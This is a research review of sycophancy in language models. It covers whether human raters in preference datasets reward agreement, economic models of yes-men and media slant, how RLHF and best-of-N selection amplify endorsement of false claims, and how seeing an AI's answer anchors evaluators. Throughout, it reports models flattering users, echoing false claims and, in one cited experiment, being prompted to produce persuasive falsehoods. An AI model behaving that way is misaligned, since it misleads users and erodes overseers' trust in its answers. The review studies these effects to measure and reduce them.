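Raters can also have a bias toward agreement and still prefer corrections on balance. Suppose they judge 90 percent of valid claims correctly but only 60 percent of invalid ones. Their margin on invalid claims is −20, which looks acceptable, but they make mistakes four times as often when the user is wrong. The auditor should therefore check whether the margin on invalid claims is negative and also compare the raters' accuracy on the two groups.

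Such a gap may arise because the raters share the user's misconception. To find out, a developer can show other raters the same two answers with the question worded neutrally, such as "Is the Great Wall visible from space?" If these raters choose the false answer just as often when no user has endorsed it, they probably believe it. If they choose it less often, the user's opinion probably influenced the original raters.

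The audit is sensitive to mistakes in the validity labels because invalid claims are rare. Suppose the auditor labels 90 percent of valid claims and 90 percent of invalid claims correctly. The "invalid" group then contains 90 invalid claims and 90 valid ones. The accurate raters choose the agreeing response for 18 of the invalid claims and 72 of the valid ones, or half of the 180. Their margin is therefore 0 instead of −60, and they appear indifferent to the truth. Rechecking every claim in the "invalid" group would prevent this, and in this example that group is only 180 of the 1,000 claims.

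### Early evidence and the effect of wording

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias toward agreement in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot responses. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices in a separate sample, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

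No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful responses.

Including truthfulness in the regression partly solves the problem of users who are usually right, because the estimated effect of agreement should then exclude the effect of accuracy. But this depends on how well GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful. If it made many mistakes, the estimate would still include some of the effect of accuracy, because responses that agree with a usually correct user are more likely to be accurate. The regression also estimated a single effect of agreement for all claims, so it can't show whether raters favored responses that agreed with false claims.

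In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and produced three kinds of reply to a user who believed each one. The sycophantic reply was a persuasive argument for the misconception, the bare correction was little more than "I don't think that's right", and the full correction explained why the user was wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the full correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 percent of the time.

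Five crowdworkers also compared each sycophantic reply with the full correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

The researchers made the test difficult on purpose. They prompted a model to deceive people, had a reward model select the best of 4,096 attempts, and did not let the crowdworkers look anything up. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so those who chose the false reply probably found it convincing rather than enjoyed having their own opinion confirmed. The 95 percent figure is also weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare correction gave the user no information.

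Confident wording can make errors harder to notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested models instructed to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers marked a subset themselves for comparison. For both factual errors and distortions of the user's request, the rates crowdworkers reported were lower than the researchers' by 5 to 8 percentage points for cautious answers and 17 to 22 points for assertive ones. Answers that people rated as more assertive also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), but the study couldn't establish whether assertiveness caused the higher ratings.

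Agreement and correction often differ in tone, which makes preference labels harder to audit. "Yes, exactly" sounds confident, while a tactful correction may begin with "I'm not sure that's quite right". A rater who prefers the agreeing response may be rewarding its confidence rather than its agreement.

Rewriting a single response can separate agreement from some of these other differences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote each response into a neutral and a sycophantic version, which were meant to be otherwise the same. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. With 100 questions, the human result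 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is evidence against a strong preference for flattery, but people may still have a mild one.

### What the split shows in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their audit to three datasets with different kinds of raters. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote on two responses, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, people in five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers converted these choices into pairs. A language model labeled the claims and scored the responses in about 42,000 cases that contained at least one claim.

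| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When the responses differed, the more agreeable one won about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. These totals are as ambiguous as the 74 percent in the earlier example. HH-RLHF has a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena, so agreement could win more often there even if the raters were equally accurate.

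The margins for particular kinds of claims are more informative:

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

One of the study's examples of a moral claim comes from a user whose landlord ignored black mold for six months. The user's daughter developed breathing problems, and the user says the landlord deserves to have his ratings destroyed through multiple accounts. A good response can sympathize with the user without endorsing fake reviews.

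If raters recognized invalid claims and cared about accuracy, the margins in the bottom row would be clearly negative. The margins for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment are close to zero, which could mean that the raters were indifferent or that some valid claims were misclassified as invalid. The study also classified each message by its least valid claim, and messages in Chatbot Arena contained 2.5 claims on average. A preferred response to an "invalid" message may therefore have agreed only with the parts that were true.

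Chance could explain the small margins too. The study reported results for groups of more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, about half of them ties, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points. Chance could easily account for the −2.3 in Community Alignment, but not for the +23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Mislabeled claims are also a less convincing explanation for the +23.4, because it is higher than the margins for valid claims in the table. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore the study's best evidence that some raters prefer agreement even when it is inappropriate.

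Factual claims would make a better test because their validity is easier to establish. In the study, Community Alignment's US annotators favored agreement by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and by only 3.4 points on valid ones. The first figure is less reassuring than the dataset's total, but it comes from 375 comparisons, and each choice among four responses supplied three of them. Its margin of error could therefore be as large as 12 points.

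Raters also have a good reason to prefer agreeable responses, because some of the alternatives wrongly contradict the user. In 6.3 percent of Chatbot Arena comparisons, only the rejected response challenged the user inappropriately, and in 2.2 percent only the preferred one did. The difference for inappropriate agreement was smaller and in the other direction, with 10.9 percent for the preferred response and 8.8 percent for the rejected one. An audit that counted only excessive agreement would miss the raters' reasonable dislike of needless correction.

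The preference for agreement also varied with the user's attitude. When Chatbot Arena users invited criticism, voters preferred the less agreeable response to invalid claims by 3.5 points. When users seemed defensive or wanted validation, voters preferred agreement by 21.8 points on valid claims and 18.8 points on contested ones. The voters are the site's users, so those who want agreement may simply be voting for it. The margin in favor of agreement also rose with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points in low-stakes cases to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

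The overall results don't depend on one grader. When two other language models repeated the grading, the margins were between 7 and 11 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and between 1.5 and 3.4 in Community Alignment. On individual pairs, however, any two graders agreed only 54 to 61 percent of the time about which response was more agreeable or whether the responses were tied. The published check covers only the overall results, not the margins for invalid claims, which matter more.

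### What ELEPHANT found

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison in *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for social sycophancy. They checked whether responses validated the user's feelings or perspective, gave indirect advice, or accepted the user's framing without question.

Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses and concluded that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. In pairs of responses to 1,445 requests for advice, 38 percent of preferred responses validated the user, compared with 33 percent of rejected ones, and 58 percent of preferred responses were indirect, compared with 54 percent of rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the figures were 5 and 4 percent for validation and 47 and 41 percent for indirectness. Preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

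Raters slightly favored validation and indirectness, but the results don't show that they favored these qualities where they were inappropriate. For example, "You're right to feel this way" may be a good reply to someone whose mother has died but a bad one to someone who has just insulted their mother. The advice data also included UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI rather than people.

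The framing result is the closest to a test of accuracy, because a response that accepts the user's framing may accept a false assumption. But finding no difference doesn't show that raters ignored false assumptions. If they rewarded responses for accepting sound assumptions and penalized them for accepting false ones, the two effects could cancel out. With 500 valid and 500 invalid claims, the accurate raters from the earlier example would choose the agreeing response exactly half the time.

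### Do raters prefer agreement?

Raters choose the more agreeable response somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, but much of this preference appears where agreement is appropriate. The evidence suggests that some people reward agreement with bad moral judgments, particularly on Chatbot Arena, and shows that people who can't check a claim sometimes choose a persuasive falsehood. It doesn't support the broader claim that people generally prefer flattery to the truth. Giving raters access to sources would help with the falsehoods but might do little about the bad moral judgments.

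The datasets may differ because developers collected their labels in different ways. A Chatbot Arena user who votes on replies to their own moral claim has a personal interest in the verdict. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to imagine themselves in the user's place, which may produce a weaker interest of the same kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have paid more attention to values because the project was designed to study them.

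The responses shown to Community Alignment's annotators were also unusual. Zhang, Milli and colleagues prompted one model to write all four at once and to "represent diverse values", because responses generated separately tended to express similar values (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). On a set of everyday prompts, four separately generated responses included one reflecting traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average, compared with 60 percent under the new method.

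Responses that express different values may still treat a factual claim the same way, which could help explain why 70 percent of the comparisons in Community Alignment were ties. If all four responses endorse a claim equally, the annotator's choice can't show a preference for or against agreement. Such ties also make it hard to interpret the finding that annotators chose a uniquely most agreeable response in only 5.3 percent of cases. Random choices would produce that figure if 21 percent of the sets contained such a response.

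Language probably doesn't explain the small margin in Community Alignment, since the margin was only +0.7 in the English-language cases. A general preference for polite responses doesn't seem to explain the large margin on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena either. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that raters in two other datasets, MultiPref and PRISM, favored polite responses, while voters in general arena data hardly did.

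These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the datasets also differ in their users, topics and models. To test that effect, a developer could randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs of responses either as if they had made the claim themselves or as outsiders. Adding a third group of outsiders with access to sources would show how many of the wrong choices came from missing knowledge.

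### What to do with the results

If the labels on invalid claims are good but scarce, the developer can give them more weight. In the example with 900 valid and 100 invalid claims, counting each invalid claim nine times gives the agreeing response 900 wins out of 1,800. Training then doesn't push a reward model that can't judge validity toward either agreement or correction. The model still won't reward the truth unless it gets better at judging claims.

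If raters prefer false or inappropriate agreement, giving their labels more weight would strengthen the bias. The developer needs new labels for these cases, perhaps from raters who have checked the claims and have no personal stake in them.

Another useful check is to add a user's wrong suggestion to questions the finished reward model otherwise gets right. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five reward models tested this way on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, switched to the user's wrong answer in 22 to 55 percent of cases.

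An audit of the labels can't rule out sycophancy from other sources. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) links sycophancy to the choice of model that generates the preference data, even when the data is neutral. A small bias in the labels may also grow during training, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues.

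## What happens when a model is trained on agreement

Economists studied what happens when people reward agreement long before anyone trained a chatbot. Two of their models show how a worker or a newspaper can become less truthful even when the people they answer to want only the truth. Each model also predicts when independent evidence will stop this from happening.

### A worker paid to match the boss

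*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgment. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* outlines the basic steps. A boss wants to know a number, such as how many extra sales an advertising campaign brought in. A worker can investigate, and more effort gives a more accurate estimate. The boss already has a rougher estimate. Because nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can't pay the worker for being right, and instead pays more the closer the worker's estimate is to the boss's own.

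This works well if the worker has no idea what the boss thinks. The worker's best guess of the boss's estimate is then their best guess of the true figure, so they do best by reporting it honestly. Careful work also brings them closer to the boss's estimate. If the boss is typically off by 20 sales, a careful worker who is typically off by 10 will be about 22 away from the boss's figure, while a careless one who is typically off by 30 will be about 36 away. The boss can therefore reward good work even when the boss's own estimate is less accurate than the worker's.

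Now suppose the careful worker's investigation points to 100 sales, but a remark by the boss suggests that the boss's figure is about 80, give or take 22. The boss also knows something about the campaign, so the worker's best estimate of the true number falls to 98. But the worker's best guess of the boss's figure is 90, so reporting 90 pays best. (These numbers assume normally distributed errors and pay that falls with the square of the gap between the worker's report and the boss's figure.) If the boss had announced 80, the worker could have reported 80 without investigating.

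Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), however, show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can make the worker both investigate and report truthfully. Independent evidence would also remove the problem in the simple version of the model. If the true sales figure later came to light, the boss could pay the worker for being close to it, and the worker would gain nothing by guessing the boss's opinion.

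Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this model should hide their opinion for as long as possible, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make theirs known. It suggests, as one explanation, that the boss's own superiors judge the boss by whether subordinates agree. Chatbot users often reveal their opinions too, as when someone asks, "The Great Wall is visible from space, right?"

### A newspaper that wants to look accurate

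*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models newspapers that want a reputation for accuracy and readers who want the truth. The newspapers aren't rewarded for agreement itself, but readers can't observe a newspaper's quality directly, so they trust it less when it contradicts what they believe.

In the model, a question has two possible answers, L and R. Readers think R is right with probability θ, which is at least one half. A high-quality newspaper always has the right answer and reports it. An ordinary newspaper has evidence that points to the right answer with probability π, which is higher than θ, and it can report what its evidence suggests or the opposite. The more likely readers think a newspaper is to be high quality, the more it will earn in future.

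Suppose θ is 0.7 and π is 0.8. Readers expect a high-quality paper to report R 70 percent of the time, but an honest ordinary paper to report it only 62 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If readers initially give the paper a 50 percent chance of being high quality, a report of R raises that to 53 percent and a report of L lowers it to 44 percent. An ordinary paper therefore has a reason to print R even when its evidence favors L.

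If readers never learn the truth, the ordinary paper slants its reports until it prints R as often as a high-quality paper would. In the version of this outcome that leaves its reports most informative, the share of its evidence for L that it misreports is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

which is 21 percent in the example. The paper now matches its readers' expectation 70 percent of the time instead of 62, while its accuracy falls from 80 to 77.9 percent. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the paper, because readers would pay more for honest reports. But an ordinary paper that reported honestly on its own would look worse than its rivals.

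Independent evidence reduces the slant. If readers always learn the truth afterward, an ordinary paper reports honestly, because a false report would expose it. If they only sometimes learn the truth, the slant shrinks as their chance of learning it rises, and disappears before that chance reaches 100 percent. If the paper in the example shares its readers' initial belief and its future profits rise in proportion to their trust, it reports honestly once readers have at least a 38 percent chance of learning the truth.

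Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict little slant in weather forecasts and more in coverage of foreign wars or the effects of taxes, where the truth emerges late or never. As evidence, they note that local sports columnists don't excessively favor the home team when they predict results. A competing newspaper can also expose a false report, but in their model, adding papers with the same owner may not help.

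A language model can end up in the same position even if it doesn't care about its reputation. If raters judge its answers the way these readers judge newspapers, they will give higher marks to answers that fit their beliefs, and training will make such answers more common. Preference labels that favor agreement therefore don't prove that raters enjoy flattery.

### How training changes the rate of agreement

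*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, works out how preference training affects such a bias. Before this training, a model asked a question containing a false claim endorses the claim in some responses and corrects it in others. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The response's reward is r, and β is the optimization strength, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

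Suppose a model endorses a false claim 30 percent of the time, and every endorsement earns one unit more reward than every correction. The odds of an endorsement start at 30 to 70. Training at strength 1 multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.72, which raises the endorsement rate to 54 percent. Training at strength 2 multiplies the original odds by e², which raises the rate to 76 percent.

| Starting rate of endorsement | Extra reward for endorsing | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
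|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | +1 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 30% | −1 | 14% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

A model that rarely endorses the claim has few endorsements to amplify, so optimization at strength 1 raises its endorsement rate from 1 percent to only 2.7 percent. The paper concludes that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the problem, but the last column shows that confidence alone may not be enough if the optimization is strong.

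Real rewards vary from one response to the next, so the general result uses a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. Let g be 1 if a response endorses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses. Then

change in the rate of endorsement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Endorsements become more common exactly when their average e^(βr) is higher than that of the other responses. In the example, at strength 1, the covariance is 0.361 and Z is 1.515, so the endorsement rate rises by 23.8 percentage points, from 30 to about 54 percent.

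At low strength, training increases the rate of whichever earns more on average, endorsements or corrections. At high strength, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse this. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten endorsements earn 0, but the tenth is a very persuasive falsehood and earns 5. Endorsements then average only 0.5, and training at strength 0.2 lowers their rate slightly, from 30 to 29 percent. Training at strength 1 raises it from 30 to 71 percent. A developer who looked only at average rewards, or only at the beginning of training, would expect the model to become more truthful.

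Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given response, then

change in the rate of endorsement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Only the ranking matters here, so a tiny but consistent advantage in reward can have a large effect. If every endorsement outranks every correction, the selected response endorses the claim whenever at least one of the N responses does. An endorsement rate of 30 percent then rises to 51 percent with two responses and 76 percent with four. A rate of 1 percent rises to 3.9 percent with four responses and 15 percent with sixteen.

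### How biased the raters have to be

The extra reward for agreement comes from comparisons between a response that endorses the claim and one that corrects it. For each pair, the researchers take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the endorsement, then average the results over all pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the average reward for endorsements minus the average reward for corrections.

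The one-unit gap in the example therefore corresponds to raters who prefer the false answer 73 percent of the time. A weaker bias can have the same effect if the optimization is stronger. If raters prefer the endorsement 60 percent of the time, each unit of optimization strength multiplies the odds by 1.5, so an endorsement rate that starts at 30 percent rises to 39 percent at strength 1 and 76 percent at strength 5.

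Checking some of the answers can reverse the bias, much as it does for the newspaper. Suppose raters choose the false answer 73 percent of the time when they haven't checked the claim, and never choose it when they have. The false answer loses most comparisons once raters check at least 32 percent of them. Raters would have to check false claims at that rate, which is difficult when nobody knows in advance which claims are false.

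Counting wins can give a different result from averaging log-odds. Suppose raters choose the endorsement 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it is so dangerous that they reject it 99 percent of the time. Endorsements win 54 percent of comparisons, yet they earn slightly less reward on average. The paper uses a similar case to show that winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. But the average reward predicts the effect of training only when optimization is very weak. In this example, endorsements rise from 30 to 37 percent at strength 1, because training mostly eliminates the dangerous ones and makes the milder ones more common.

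Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The researchers prove that a large enough bias still produces a higher average reward for endorsements, but the threshold can be high. If all the true and predicted preference rates for these pairs lie between 10 and 90 percent, and the reward model's predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average, the guarantee requires a bias equivalent to choosing the endorsement about 64 percent of the time.

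The researchers suggest that raters may have this bias because they like supportive answers or share the user's misconception. The researchers also conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the question judges the responses. They didn't test this, but the votes on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena are consistent with it.

### Penalizing agreement with false claims

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false claim. If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among endorsements and m₀ is the average among corrections, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

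λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the simple example λ is 1, which cancels the extra reward exactly. In the example with persuasive falsehoods it is 1.76 at strength 1, although endorsements earned less than corrections on average. Among all the models that endorse the claim no more often than the starting model did, this one stays closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced, so it should lose as little as possible of what training was meant to teach.

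The penalty only returns the rate to 30 percent, when it should be zero. It also requires the developer to know which claims are false, since penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. If the detector of agreement is imperfect, training may also produce responses that support a false claim without triggering the detector, for example by mentioning only the facts in the claim's favor.

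*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* doesn't test this penalty, but it cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new questions, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all false claims. This keeps endorsements of false claims from increasing on average, but the model could still endorse some of them more often.

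### How often agreement earns more reward

To find out how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers used factual questions with a user's opinion added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on people's preferences, then scored the responses.

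On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses received a higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user suggested an answer. On the other 60 to 70 percent, corrections generally got the higher reward, so these reward models would usually have trained a model toward truthful answers.

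The figure is a rough estimate of how often reward models favor falsehoods. The two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in style as well as content, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some questions also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might recognize more errors, although size made little difference among these three.

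The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of selecting responses by reward. They used a different language model to write new responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to endorse the user's belief on questions where agreement had earned more reward, and less likely on questions where corrections had earned more. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of this effect, and it means a developer can identify the questions at risk before training.

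They also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. A result from one model can't show how often preference training has this effect.

### Testing models at every stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Each model learned first to predict text, then from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The last stage used methods that train the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

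Three tests were used to measure sycophancy, and a higher score means more of it in each. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. An opinion test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user's stated view, where 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting their framing.

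| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Change from preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
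| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |

Sycophancy was already common before preference training, which raised it in four of the nine comparisons by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, including those where it fell, the average change was an increase of only 0.3 points. The first column is less reliable than the others because models at that stage often gave incoherent answers.

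OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests after preference training, while SmolLM3 didn't on any of them. Preference training can therefore contribute to sycophancy, even if it usually isn't the main cause.

Percentage points also understate changes near the top of the scale. When Tülu 3 rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent on the opinion test, its odds of siding with the user roughly doubled. The ELEPHANT scores average several behaviors that can move in different directions. Preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to validate people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong (from 74.0 to 87.6 percent of cases) but less likely to accept the user's framing in requests for advice (from 89.5 to 81.1 percent).

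The largest later increase came during OLMo 3's final training stage, when its score on the opinion test rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the increase didn't come from training on preferences. Rewarding a model for correct answers to questions with verifiable answers may do nothing to stop it from echoing opinions.

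Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning data and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four datasets that activated it most strongly in each model were also fine-tuning datasets.

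This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of math word problems, including one about a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighing his cows. Solving such problems isn't sycophantic, so the measurement must be picking up something else as well, perhaps the named characters or cheerful wording that Yang and colleagues noticed in high-scoring data. Counting examples can also mislead, because preference training teaches a model the difference between two responses, and even a small dataset can teach a consistent difference.

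### Who supplied the preferences

The preference labels used to train these three models probably came mostly from AI systems. One part of OLMo 3's data is called "llm_judged". Part of SmolLM3's data is named after two models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, which suggests that its developers may have treated the larger model's responses as better. Tülu 3's data includes a version of UltraFeedback, the AI-rated dataset. Yang and colleagues don't establish that people labeled these pairs, though they describe preference training as using pairs annotated by people.

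If AI systems did supply the labels, the test scores can't show whether human preferences make models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues checked one set of human preferences, 1,000 pairs of replies from Reddit. The preferred reply activated the sycophancy pattern more strongly in about 52 percent of pairs, which is a very slight preference for sycophancy. But they didn't train a model on these pairs, and the people voting on Reddit usually hadn't written the post being replied to.

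Human preferences may also have influenced SmolLM3 earlier, during fine-tuning, because larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. If human raters made a commercial model sycophantic and SmolLM3 learned from that model's answers, the tests would show SmolLM3 becoming sycophantic during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence.

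### How far the two studies conflict

The studies mostly answer different questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes what happens when agreeing with a false claim earns more reward than correcting it. Its theory requires the starting model to endorse some false claims, since training can't amplify a response that never occurs. Yang and colleagues found that their starting models were often sycophantic. The theory also allows preference training to reduce sycophancy when corrections earn more, as they did on most of the questions in the reward experiment. One would therefore expect a mixture of increases and decreases.

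The theory traces amplification to raters' preferences, and the paper proposing it presents it as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models. OLMo 3's results are a reason for caution about that change, because its sycophancy rose on all three tests even though its preference labels probably came from AI. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that commercial models acting as judges chose sycophantic responses more often than people did.

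Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, with the text and example answers that models learn from. That is sensible for models like the three they tested, but their results don't show that human approval is harmless, because none of those models went through anything like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which rewarded users' approval directly.

A direct test would train four copies of one fine-tuned model on the same pairs of responses at the same optimization strength. The labels would come from the people who wrote the questions for the first copy, independent raters for the second, AI for the third and people who had checked the claims for the fourth. If the first copy endorsed false claims more often than the fourth, the difference would show how much training on unchecked approval had added to the model's existing sycophancy.

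## How to keep evaluators' judgments independent of the AI's answer

An evaluator's approval is a separate check on an AI only if the evaluator would probably have rejected a wrong answer. Evaluators may approve a wrong answer because they saw it before forming their own view, or because they had no time to check it.

### How seeing an answer changes a judgment

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one encounters. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and showed that even an irrelevant figure can have this effect. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, then learns that an AI's estimate is 60 percent. Researchers measure the AI's influence with the weight of advice:

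weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

If the pathologist settles on 50 percent, the weight is 0.5, halfway between ignoring the AI (0) and adopting its estimate (1). That is about right for an adviser who is independent and as accurate as the pathologist. But a developer who uses the pathologist's final figure to check the AI will find a gap of 10 points instead of 20, even though nobody has learned anything new about the sample.

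*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps people to make their own judgment before seeing an AI's. In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read about three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward either guilt or innocence. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI, that fit the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group rated the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high before seeing the assessment. The other group first confirmed or changed the assessment, then gave its own rating.

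In the third case, 66.2 percent of the people who judged before seeing the wrong assessment gave the rating that the statements supported, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw it first. But after the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their rating, only 43.2 percent of them ended up with the right one. The figure for the other group at the same step was 34.2 percent, and chance could explain the difference.

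Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, although *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on grading AI output, describes the result as "blind agreement". The published figures imply that 67 others chose "medium" at that step, so a wrong answer from an AI can distort people's judgments even when they don't accept it.

A second experiment used 260 participants, nine cases, clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first averaged 18.1, while those who had seen the AI's assessment averaged 28.2. When the AI wrongly suggested innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Again, judging first didn't make people's final decisions more accurate when the AI was wrong. After confirming or changing the AI's assessment, about 30 percent of each group were right on all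 three misleading cases.

A developer who asks evaluators to judge before they see the AI's answer should save that first judgment and use it to check the AI. Saving only the judgment they revise after seeing the answer would lose most of the benefit of asking first.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

The participants in those experiments were laypeople, but experts are also affected. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall. It also influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and more when they were short of time. The experts gave up correct estimates after seeing wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more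 common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some reversals might have happened anyway.

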